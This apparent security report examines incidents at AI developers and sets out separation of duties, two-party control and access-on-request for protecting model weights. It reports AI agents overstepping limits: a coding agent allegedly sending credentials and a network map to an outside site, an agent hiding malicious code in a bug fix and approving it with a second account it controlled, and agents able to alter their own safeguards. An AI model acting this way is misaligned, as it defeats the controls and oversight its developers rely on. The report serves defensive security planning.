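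The larger failure on the same platforms involved no intruder. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block answers likely to help someone build a biological weapon, but its human-feedback platforms bypassed these classifiers entirely until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 workers with access generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers.

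The cause was a setting attached to the traffic, called a flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Roughly 400,000 exchanges a day passed with no recorded warnings. An alarm for any large source of traffic that produces no warnings would probably have exposed the fault within days. Anthropic could have prevented it by accepting the flag only from its own employees' accounts and keeping the record separate from the blocking.

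Anthropic planned to vet partners more thoroughly whenever it relaxed safeguards for them, to make up for the missing protection. These plans date from October 2024 and remain on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (Anthropic, 2026). On the feedback platforms, the safeguards were off and only the vendors had vetted the workers. Anthropic concedes that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it considers. It adds in a footnote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role, in which workers deliberately try to get dangerous answers, would have been enough.

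Afterwards, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

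This is reassuring about ordinary labellers but less so about red-teamers. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for an attacker, and a red-teamer's dangerous questions would have looked like normal work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged red-teaming ones, staff read about 8% of the group in which such an attacker would have been hardest to spot. If five of the 378 were misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. A small team could have read all 378 fairly quickly.

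The accounts also differ slightly on what the search covered. The Next Web reports that it covered every message people sent in the period, but according to the commentary it covered only the transcripts Anthropic had kept. If Anthropic had deleted some transcripts, the search could not have found misuse in them.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges. thezvi disagrees with that reasoning, arguing that someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The transcripts alone are not enough to test either position, because a short exchange that helped might look much like one that didn't.

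Neither The Next Web nor the commentary explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap ended in the same month as the API-key incident and on the same platforms, so the investigation of the key may have exposed it, but this is a guess. Anthropic now admits that its February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were still off, did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and it thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist.

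### One testing firm and three developers

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, was reportedly the common supplier in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The details available for Anthropic show how such a failure can happen, but the incidents at OpenAI and Meta may have had different causes.

In Anthropic's case, nobody noticed at the time that the misconfigured test environment described earlier had let models into real computer systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic found the first three incidents only through a large review it began after the events at OpenAI. The office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered which period the review covered or whether there were other incidents.

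Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. thezvi makes the stronger claim that a model did have open access on 141,006 occasions. Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000, so checking a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. Even the full scan was incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts missed a set that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January 2026 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

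The missing control was a test of the environment's limits by someone other than the firm that built it. Before each batch of tests, a small program inside the environment could try to contact a harmless outside address, and the batch would start only if the attempt failed. This check takes seconds and doesn't rely on the supplier's assurances. But it works only when the environment isn't meant to have internet access. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and 10 of its 122 runs of one challenge led to actions against real targets. Tests like that need someone who monitors the run and can stop it.

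When developers share a testing firm, one mistake can reach all their models at once, though sharing doesn't necessarily raise any one developer's risk. Suppose any testing firm has a 10% chance of a serious misconfiguration in a year. If three developers use three independent firms, the chance that all three are affected in the same year is 0.1%. If they share one firm that uses the same set-up for all of them, the chance is 10%. Each developer's own risk is 10% in both cases. Sharing may also leave all three without a tester while the firm repairs the fault. One repair protects all three, provided the firm tells every customer about a fault found at any of them. The contract should require this, and a developer that can't go a few weeks without outside testing should keep a second firm ready.

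### The disputed Accenture case

In October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had given a personal AI agent access to a Pentagon system. An AI developer could have the same problem, because many of its contractors use coding agents.

Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises an allegation that a contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a centralised system used by several intelligence agencies. The contractor allegedly gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This reportedly gave the agent administrator permissions and let it bypass the security controls of a normal login. The system ran on a network for unclassified information that is heavily secured but connected to the internet.

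The agent then appears to have sent the credentials and a map of the network to a third-party website. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a longer summary from a Chinese news site, adds that NIST had marked the website as high-risk because a flaw in it could let attackers feed instructions to coding agents and steal credentials. By this account, the agent ran undetected for two months, and Accenture did not at first report the matter to the government. WIRED found no evidence that hackers had entered classified systems. But experts it interviewed warned that someone with the leaked credentials could plant malicious code on the unclassified network, and that staff might later move that code to a classified one.

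Accenture disputes all this. Its spokesperson said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual duties. According to 凤凰网, the company did not say who had investigated. The Defense Department declined to comment on the status of its systems. Because the allegations rely on unnamed sources and the denial relies on an unpublished investigation, the public evidence is not enough to settle what happened.

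Some headlines make firmer claims than the reporting. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) states the connection as fact in its title, but its summary says only that the agent "appears" to have sent the logins. The title of *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026) goes further and describes the data as sent.

If the allegation is right, a program could use the contractor's login on its own, and the network let it contact a site unrelated to the work. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked the transfer even with the agent already inside the network. A managed laptop that runs only approved programs might have stopped the agent from starting. Requiring frequent logins with a security key would at least have made it inconvenient to keep the agent connected. Under the 12-hour limit that NIST sets for its highest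 assurance level, the contractor would have had to touch the key about 120 times in two months.

Contractors will keep using agents, so a ban alone is likely to push them towards personal accounts. The founder of Hunter Strategy, a consultancy, told WIRED that government contractors are under pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply, but risk losing the contract if they admit to an incident. An AI developer can make personal accounts less tempting by supplying an approved agent with its own identity and narrower permissions than the contractor's. It can also agree in the contract that promptly reporting an honest mistake will not by itself end the work.

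### The cases against the controls

The table treats the two accounts of Mythos Preview as one incident, which is an inference. The controls in the last column are also inferred from the published accounts.

| Case | Control missing or failed | How it came to light | How long it lasted | What would have stopped or shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview | Limits on which models a vendor's key could reach; detection of unusual use | An outside tip | About two weeks for Mythos Preview; several weeks for the route | A list of permitted models for each key; a daily check of use against assigned work |
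| Contractor chats without biological filters | Restriction of an internal flag to employees; a separate record of warnings; vetting | Not established; possibly the investigation of the API key | Eleven months | Accepting the flag only from employees; an alarm when warnings fall to zero |
| Anthropic's incidents in a third party's test environment, reportedly Irregular's | Isolation from the internet; the developer's own check of it | A review prompted by events at OpenAI; the fourth incident while staff gathered transcripts for METR | Not established for the first three; about seven months undetected for the fourth | A connection test before each batch; a duty to warn every customer of a fault |
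| Accenture contractor's agent (disputed) | Separate identity for agents; limits on outgoing connections | Not established | Two months, according to WIRED's sources | A list of permitted destinations; approved programs only; an approved agent with narrow permissions |

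## Dividing duties so that no one person can act alone

Separation of duties ensures that nobody holds every permission a sensitive task needs. It guards against a single point of failure in people's permissions, like the one in Anthropic's settings, where one wrongly set flag switched off both the biological filters and the record of what they would have blocked.

### Where the rule comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, "separation of privilege", holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people, programs or organisations can each hold a key, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. Bank safe-deposit boxes are the paper's everyday example. Saltzer and Schroeder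 credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, drew on accounting practice. Military systems mainly tried to stop people reading secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error and had long guarded against both by dividing each transaction among several employees. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes payment, so a clerk who orders from an invented supplier has no delivery record to support the payment.

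In Clark and Wilson's integrity model, users can change important data only through certified programs. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and someone must check that the list assigns conflicting steps to different people. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, so at an AI developer, the engineer who certifies the tool for exporting weights could not use it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting that computer scientists and officials held in October 1987 in response to the paper that introduced the model.

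NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) contains the modern wording. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to document which duties need different people and to set permissions to match. AC-3(2) covers dual authorization, or two-person control, in which two authorized people must approve commands the organisation has chosen before they run. NIST's *Separation of Duties* page places AC-5 in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, and NIST (2026) assumes the moderate baseline in its outline of controls for predictive AI.

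AC-5 leaves each organisation to list the duties it will separate, but advises that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit records. Related NIST guidance, reproduced in Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4*, suggests separating programming, testing, system management and network security. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* adds physical security and provisioning, which includes setting up accounts. None of these lists mentions model weights, so an AI developer has to write its own list.

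### How it differs from least privilege and two-party control

An engineer who maintains the training code may need to write changes and approve other people's. Least privilege allows both permissions because the job requires them, but the engineer could then approve their own changes. Separation of duties prevents that. Least privilege is still necessary, because an AI developer can divide duties correctly among people who all have far more access than they need.

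Two-party control requires two people, who may hold identical permissions, to agree to one action. For example, two of the 25 staff who can read the weights might have to agree before either opens the file. This prevents a lone thief from opening the file but takes up a colleague's time whenever somebody opens it. Separation of duties splits permissions between people, so that nobody who can read the weights can also change the outbound network rules, for example. It adds little daily work, but a thief can still read the weights and may find another way to get them out.

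*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft developed with leading AI developers and other specialists, describes what RAND's security level 5 would require. It requires dual authorization for operations on the most sensitive weights, and at least one of the two people must be a custodian, a role with the strictest vetting.

The draft suggests enforcing this with an approval system or with split knowledge, in which neither person has the whole key. Suppose the key is 1011. One person receives a random string, 0110, and the other receives 1101. The key has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, because every four-digit key remains equally likely. An approval system is easier to run, but its administrator may be able to forge an approval. Split knowledge avoids that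 problem, but once a computer combines the strings, the key's safety depends on that computer's security.

### Static and dynamic separation

A program can check for conflicts if the rule is precise enough. Let perm(u) be the set of permissions that user u holds. A conflict set, C, is a set of permissions that together complete a sensitive act. Static separation requires that

C ⊈ perm(u), for every user u and every conflict set C.

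No user may hold every permission in a conflict set. If the set is {read weights, change outbound rules}, a person may read weights and write code. The account system should refuse to also give that person control of the outbound rules, because they would then hold the whole set.

Dynamic separation allows one person to hold both permissions but not to use both on the same item. The system therefore has to record done(u, x), the set of permissions that user u has already used on item x. Before u uses permission p on x, the system checks that

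C ⊈ done(u, x) ∪ {p}, for every conflict set C.

Suppose Ana writes change 4127 to the training code. The system does not let her approve it, because no one may both write and approve the same change. She can still approve change 4128, which Ben wrote.

Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but met neither those criteria nor the rules of Clark and Wilson's 1987 model. A system can therefore divide duties well without fitting the model, so a reviewer should find out what each person can actually do.

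Code review suits dynamic separation of duties because most people competent to review training code also write it, so a static rule would exclude the best reviewers. The "item" has to be the exact text the reviewer approved, or an author could add a line afterwards. Any later edit should cancel the approval, and everyone who edited the change should count as an author.

Access to weights and control over outbound network rules need static separation, which means that no one person may ever hold both permissions. A thief with both could copy the weights to a neglected server in March and open a route out for them in May. Because these actions involve different items, checking each item separately would not reveal the theft.

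Either form fails if the list of permissions is incomplete. The storage system records who can read weights and the cloud console records who can change network rules, so a dangerous combination of the two may not appear in either record. NIST warns that separation-of-duties violations can span systems. The list also has to include permissions a person gets through a group or a service account, and any granted on request.

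### A second factor is not a second person

A login that needs a password and a security key is like a lock with two keys held by one person. The second factor gives stronger proof that this person is the contractor, but it does not require anyone else to judge whether the contractor should take a given action. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, it protects against accidents, such as a leaked password, and some deceptions, such as a false login page, but not against a breach of trust.

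*AI Insider Risk* describes human insiders as trusted people who abuse that trust in ways that could cause harm. A dishonest contractor already has a valid password and key, so adding more authentication factors would only confirm the contractor's identity without preventing the abuse. A colleague whose approval is required can refuse a harmful request, and may also notice an honest mistake or a request that malware sent from the contractor's open session.

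Two-factor login requires two people if one keeps the password and another keeps the security key. This arrangement suits the owner account at the developer's cloud provider, because that account can override almost everything else. The two people should also check that neither can reset the other's factor, for example through a recovery email address.

### A duty matrix for the invented developer

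The matrix covers seven duties. Setting approval policy means deciding which actions need a second person and who that person can be. Keeping logs means controlling where they are stored and being able to alter or delete them. Many more people can safely read them. "Never" marks a static conflict, and "Same change" marks a dynamic one. A dash means the two duties together are not enough to complete a sensitive act.

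| | Write training code | Approve code | Read weights | Change outbound rules | Manage accounts | Set approval policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve code | Same change | | | | | |
| Read weights | – | – | | | | |
| Change outbound rules | – | – | Never | | | |
| Manage accounts | Never | Never | Never | Never | | |
| Set approval policy | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | |
| Keep logs | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

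The next table gives the reason for each conflict.

| Combination | What one person could do |
|---|---|
| Write and approve the same code | Put a hidden change into the next training run |
| Read weights, change outbound rules | Copy the weights and open a way out for them |
| Manage accounts, write code | Invent a colleague who approves the change |
| Manage accounts, approve code | Invent an author and approve that author's change |
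| Manage accounts, read weights | Invent the second person who must agree to the reading |
| Manage accounts, change outbound rules | Give an invented colleague the weights and let the copy out |
| Set policy, write code | Exempt their own changes from approval |
| Set policy, approve code | Make their own approval enough where the policy required two |
| Set policy, read weights | Remove the need for a second person at the file |
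| Set policy, change outbound rules | Remove the need for a second person to approve a new destination |
| Set policy, manage accounts | Remove the check on new permissions, then grant them |
| Keep logs, any other duty | Erase the evidence of misusing that duty |

The conflict between setting policy and approving code is the weakest of these, because someone else would still have to write a harmful change. An AI developer short of staff could let one person do both jobs before relaxing the other separations.

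A table of pairs also misses sets of three permissions that are dangerous only together. Suppose one permission lets a person copy the encrypted weights, another releases the decryption key and a third opens a network route out. A person would need all three to steal usable weights. The matrix avoids this problem because its "read weights" duty includes the key. A developer that uses separate permissions for the file and the key should add the set of three to its automatic check.

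### Duties a contractor should never hold

A contractor should hold only one of the seven duties, writing code, and an employee should approve every change. Managing accounts, setting policy and keeping logs give control over other people's access or the evidence of how they used it. Reading weights and changing outbound rules each provide half of the access needed to steal the weights. If a vendor reports a departure a week late, a former contractor could keep any of these powers for that week.

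One reason to bar contractors from approving code is that two contractors from the same vendor are not fully independent. Their employer can pressure both, and if one was hired under a false name, whoever placed that person may have placed the other too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states are seeking access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting people hired remotely through deception. Some of these applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images.

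This advice is stricter than NIST's. AC-6(6) prohibits privileged access by people outside the organisation, but NIST counts contractors as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to employees. Under the stricter rule, a network specialist on contract can still draft a change for an employee to read and apply, but the employee has to understand the change, or the contractor is in effect making it alone.

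### Small teams

Five people can cover all seven duties without a conflict. One manages accounts, one sets policy, one keeps the logs, a fourth reads weights and the fifth changes outbound rules. These last two also write code and approve each other's changes. Giving each person a deputy brings the total to ten, which the hypothetical developer can easily find among its 300 staff. A start-up with four engineers cannot fill the five roles and has to use substitutes.

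The best substitute is probably to keep the logs where the engineers can't tamper with them, either with an outside firm or in storage that blocks deletions for a year. An engineer could still turn off logging at the source, so someone outside the team should receive an alarm when the records stop arriving.

The start-up could also have a colleague review each sensitive action the next day. This works for a faulty code change, which the team can reverse before the next training run. It works badly for weights, since someone with a fast connection can copy out a terabyte in 13 minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording could replace prevention in computer systems, because a clever attacker can undo the damage that would have revealed the break-in and erase any records stored inside the system.

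Changes to network rules and policy could instead take effect only 24 hours after the whole team is notified. This gives an honest colleague who reads the notice time to object. It also holds up urgent repairs, so the team will want an exception for them, which a thief could use too.

### Administrators who can change the rules

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking O'Hara's own permission isn't enough to answer this, because O'Hara might be able to change who has access to the file, or change who can make that change, and so on.

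An account manager at the invented developer has no permission to read weights, but may be able to add any account, including their own, to the group that has it. The conflict check should therefore cover everything a person can obtain without anyone else's agreement. Under this check, an unrestricted account manager holds every conflict set alone, however carefully the developer has divided the other duties.

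The remedy is to require two-party control for the few changes that could undo the matrix: additions to sensitive groups, changes to approval policy, and changes to the system that enforces both. NIST's AC-3(3), mandatory access control, is stricter and prevents people with access from passing their privileges to others or changing the rules. It allows named exceptions, though, and the developer has to ask O'Hara's question about each one.

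Some administrators have powers that don't appear on any permission list. If four of the 15 administrators run the cluster, they may be able to read the weights from the memory of a running job. If so, 29 people can read the weights instead of 25, and none of the extra four should control the outbound rules. Hardware that hides a job's memory from the machine's administrators would remove this access, but Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial AI processors still fall short of the requirements in their draft.

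### Automation accounts and AI agents

Scripts often run with permissions that the developer has divided among several people. A service account that releases new training code may be able to merge the code, start the job, read the weights and open network connections. Anyone who can edit its script can use all of these permissions. AC-6(8) addresses this danger, because a program that runs with more privileges than its user can indirectly give the user those privileges. The conflict check should add the permissions of each service account to those of the people who control it. If the result contains a conflict set, the developer should split the account into several, with different people in charge of each script.

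Shared accounts can let one person count as two. Someone with a personal login and the password to a team account can write a change under one name and approve it under the other. Saltzer and Schroeder define the "principal", the entity that receives permissions, as the unit of accountability. An approval rule that compares account names works only if each account belongs to one person and nobody has two accounts that can approve.

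AI agents combine these problems because a single agent may work for several people. If a contractor who can only write code asks an agent to merge a change, and the agent has an approver's permissions, the contractor has in effect approved it. A sensible rule is to give each task only the permissions that the agent and the person asking have in common:

perm(task) = perm(agent) ∩ perm(person)

If an agent's permissions on a task are limited to those of the person who assigned it, a contractor who may only write code cannot use an agent to approve or merge it. This rule is harder to apply when an agent takes instructions from several people or from documents it reads. Limiting the task to what everyone who supplied the instructions may do is safe, but often leaves the agent unable to do enough to be useful. The agent can then prepare the action for a person with the right permission to carry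 out.

Agents may also be able to change the controls on themselves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory whose coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to modify it. This is close to combining two duties in the matrix, writing code and setting policy. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes that insiders' special knowledge of an organisation can help them exploit its weaknesses, and that AI models may increasingly have such knowledge. The developer should store the safeguards' code where agents cannot write to it, and have a person approve every change.

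A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a human approver, especially if it runs the same model as the first. Both agents may miss the same fault, and whoever controls their instructions controls both approvals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) asks developers to report how much model-written code enters production without human review, and whether models can raise their own access. It also warns that controls of this kind become harder to rely on once models surpass people in software engineering and cybersecurity. Separation of duties still limits what one agent can do by ordinary means, but an agent can get around those limits if it finds a flaw in the system that enforces them.

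### Collusion

Separation of duties means a theft requires two people to cooperate, which they sometimes will. Suppose each of the 25 staff authorized to read weights has a 1% chance of being dishonest in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, and a second factor does not change it. If any two of the 25 must agree, a theft is possible only if at least two of them are dishonest, which has a chance of about 2.6%. If the second person must come from a separate group of five, the chance falls to about 1.1%.

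These figures are too high in one respect, because two dishonest colleagues may never discover each other. They also assume that the two cases are independent, which makes them too low when a foreign intelligence service has recruited one person and can look for a second. Choosing the second person from a different team, with a different manager, makes that search harder.

A developer can require three people by applying the conflict check to pairs:

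C ⊈ perm(u) ∪ perm(v), for every two users u and v.

A task can require three people only if its conflict set (the permissions that must be split between people) has at least three permissions, such as copying the encrypted weights, releasing the key and opening the network route. Each extra person makes collusion harder, but also makes it more likely that legitimate work stops because somebody is ill.

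NIST suggests rotating who gives dual authorization, so that the same two people do not always work together. The rotation should stay within one duty, because an employee who moves from reading weights to managing the network could hide a copy of the weights in the first job and send it out in the second, without ever holding both permissions at once. When someone does move between conflicting duties, the developer should remove the old permission first and search for copies they may have left behind.

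Vetting is the other defence, and it has limits too. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose screening custodians again every 13 months, with interviews of the custodians and their referees. They concede that private companies can learn only a limited amount about a person, and that defending against the most capable states may require government help. The limits of vetting are one reason they require two people to authorize operations on the weights.

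## Why access on request can undo the division of duties

Requiring two people to authorize an operation on the weights protects the weights only if the second person would refuse a bad request. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built systems in which staff ask for access to weights instead of holding it all the time. Under such a system, an engineer could collect a forbidden combination of permissions by asking for one on Monday and another on Thursday, and the developer can still show an auditor a duty matrix that nobody violates.

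### Held and obtainable permissions

The argument has six steps.

1. A sensitive act, such as stealing the weights, needs every permission in a conflict set C.
2. The developer divides duties by making sure that no one person holds all of C.
3. Where staff can request permissions, a person may hold none of C and still be able to get each part of it.
4. If approvers grant nearly every request that looks reasonable, being allowed to ask for a permission is almost the same as having it, apart from a short wait.
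5. Every permission in C has honest uses, so a request for any one of them can look reasonable.
6. One person can therefore assemble C request by request, and a check of the permissions people hold may never detect it.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The conclusion doesn't follow if someone compares each request with the access the same person already has or recently had, and refuses any request that would complete a set of permissions the division of duties is meant to keep apart. Whether a request process preserves that division depends mostly on whether anyone makes this comparison.

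The static check on the duty matrix was C ⊈ perm(u), where perm(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds. A stricter check is

C ⊈ obt(u), for every user u and every conflict set C,

where obt(u) contains everything u holds and everything u could get by asking. To calculate it, the developer starts with perm(u) and adds each permission that u may request and that approvers almost always grant. Some of these open up further requests. Joining a project team, for example, may let a person ask for that team's tools. The developer therefore repeats the step until the set stops growing. "Almost always" needs a number, and the developer can take one from its own records, for instance permissions for which approvers granted at least 95% of past requests.

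At the invented developer, perm(u) might contain a conflict set for nobody while obt(u) contains one for most of the 300 staff.

### Two reasonable requests

Carla, an employee at the invented developer, works on making models load faster. She can write code but holds none of the other six duties in the matrix.

On Monday, the best model fails to load on some new machines. Carla asks for four hours of read access to the weights. The head of the model team knows about the fault and approves. When the permission expires, a copy of the weights is still on a test disk, either because Carla put it there on purpose or her test script didn't delete it.

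On Thursday, one of her jobs can't download a software library. She asks for two hours' permission to change the outbound network rules so that she can allow the site that hosts it. A network administrator recognises the site, sees the short time limit and approves the request.

The matrix marks this combination "Never", but Carla held only one of the two permissions at a time, so a check of current permissions would have passed all week. For the next two hours she can open a route to any address, and a terabyte takes 13 minutes to send on a fast connection. Monday's expiry ended her permission to read the original file but did not affect the copy. Neither approver was careless, given what each could see. Carla may be honest too, since an intruder who had taken over her account could have sent the same two requests.

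Other cells of the matrix fail in the same way.

| Conflict | First request | Second request | What the person can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage accounts, approve code | "A new colleague needs an account today" | "Reviews are behind, add me for this week" | Invent an author and approve that author's change |
| Read weights, keep logs | "I need to check a damaged file" | "Log storage is full, let me clear old records" | Copy the weights and erase the evidence |
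| Set approval policy, any other duty | "One of our approvers has left, let me update the list" | Any request at all | Choose who approves it |

The last row is the most dangerous because the first request removes the obstacle to all the others.

### How approval becomes empty

Some systems approve requests automatically, for example when the requester is on the right team or on call, or when nobody has answered within a few hours. This is sensible for access to the staff calendar, but for a permission in a conflict set it means that no second person reviews the request, even though the log still records it as "approved".

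More often a person does approve the request, but with too little information. The form shows a name, a permission and the word "debugging", but not what the requester will run, what else they can reach this week or whether a colleague refused the same request an hour ago. The number of requests makes this worse. If each of the 300 staff makes one request per working day and ten people share the approvals, each approver gets 30 a day. Five minutes on each would take two and a half hours, so most will probably get a few seconds.

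Approvers also do each other favours. Ana approves Ben's requests because Ben approves hers, and either would find it awkward to be the first to ask questions. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. But an intruder in Ben's account is then more likely to get access, because Ana is used to approving Ben's requests.

Temporary grants can overlap or follow one another without a gap. Someone who gets a seven-day permission and renews it every sixth day has standing access. Two short grants for different projects can also overlap for an afternoon, and if different systems issue them, there may be no record in either system that one person held both.

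Sometimes the requester controls the approver's account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which AI agents acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Anybody can open an account on a public project like this one. Inside a company, the same trick requires a shared login, a service account or the power to create users, and many engineers have at least one of these.

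Finally, staff under pressure may treat ordinary work as an emergency if normal approval takes, say, two hours and emergency access takes two minutes.

### What requests do better than standing access

Even with these problems, access on request is better than standing access in nearly every respect. Suppose each of the 25 staff who can read weights at the invented developer needs the file for eight hours a month and requests access each time. An intruder who takes over one of their accounts at a random moment then has only about a 1% chance of finding the permission active.

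If a stolen account doesn't already have the access an intruder wants, the intruder has to request it. They must invent a reason, get a person to approve it, and leave a record of the account, the time and the explanation. The account's real owner may also receive a notice about a request they never made. Requiring requests also lets unneeded permissions lapse, because people who change projects stop asking for them.

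The size of this benefit depends on the approvers. If they grant every request within ten minutes, the process delays an intruder by at most ten minutes and creates a log entry. The developer should keep the request process but stop counting people who are eligible to request access as people without it.

### Anthropic's two-party control

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access that carried only the permissions needed. The company also planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights. By May 2025, the system for requesting access was running. It required a security key, a stated justification and a second person's approval, and access expired automatically after a set time.

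Anthropic expects that a thief who has taken over one account will be less likely to reach the weights, and that the security team will have less to monitor because fewer people have access at any moment. Both benefits are plausible. A stolen password doesn't work without the security key, and an approver who contacts the requester should catch a request from a hijacked session.

Anthropic's published description omits most of the details needed to judge whether the approval preserves a division of duties. It doesn't state how long approved access lasts, how many people can be the second party, whether the requester chooses that person, or whether the approver sees the requester's other permissions. By February 2026, Anthropic described the control as covering "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, with some details withheld for safety. The wider coverage is an improvement, but it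 also makes comparing requests more important, because one person may now be able to request several of the permissions needed for a theft.

The permission also appears from the description to cover a period of access rather than a particular action. Even a one-hour limit would leave enough time to copy the weights over a fast connection, so preventing that depends on Anthropic's limit on outgoing bandwidth.

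Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes to sensitive code and assigns critical parts of the code to designated teams. Its model Claude helps review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. This lets reviewers focus on the changes that matter. But a small update after approval is also a good place to hide something, so a person should still read the final version of any change to code that controls access or training.

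### OpenAI's AccessManager in 2024

In June 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal service through which researchers and developers requested permissions. OpenAI's current system may differ, so the description is useful mainly as an example of a design.

AccessManager passed each decision to approvers named in a policy, which OpenAI could make strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one party. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set time unless somebody renewed them. Merging code into the branch that configured the infrastructure also required more than one approval, which protected the rules to some extent.

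Unusually, OpenAI used GPT-4 to help users choose which access to request. When a user searched for a resource, the model suggested roles (named bundles of permissions) that would give access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer people towards specific roles and away from broad, generic ones. A person who can't find the right narrow role will ask for a broad one that certainly works.

A model that suggests roles also makes permissions easier to obtain. It can recommend a role that grants access to more than the storage a user requested, and the user has little reason to object. OpenAI relied on people to catch such mistakes when a user requested the role and, if the role's policy required it, during multi-party approval. The check was weaker for roles without that step. OpenAI's account doesn't mention comparing a request with the person's other grants. A model could make that comparison and warn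 the approver when a role would give someone a combination of permissions that no one person should hold, although an exact rule is more reliable when those combinations are known.

OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes required exceptions, with other controls to compensate. An exception to an approval policy is a permission that a user can obtain, so it belongs in obt(u).

### Anthropic's definition of an insider

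The most public argument about permissions that people can get on request concerns a footnote in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks. At the time, the policy set security standards that rose with a model's abilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) required the company to be highly protected against most attackers who tried to steal weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides insider risk into two classes. "Basic" risk comes from people who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" risk comes from people who have persistent access or "can request time-limited access" to those systems. ASL-3 covers only basic risk. The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic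 announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading, since the definition depends on a person's access and not on skill. The definition also supports the argument about obtainable permissions, because it puts a person who could ask for access in the same class as one who has it all the time, despite the security key, the justification and the second party. At the invented developer, the class has 25 members if only the 25 readers may ask for access, and 300 if any employee may ask, even in a month when only 20 people do.

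Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this threat involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, so the relatively few employees able to steal a model would not change the risk much. The second danger was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company expected the harm in this case to come from AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

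Critics outside the company objected within days that nobody outside knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If that phrase meant any use of the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff. The critics also pointed out that organised criminals, whom ASL-3 does cover, commonly get in by taking over an employee's account. They doubted that a company could be well protected against such groups without also being protected against its own staff.

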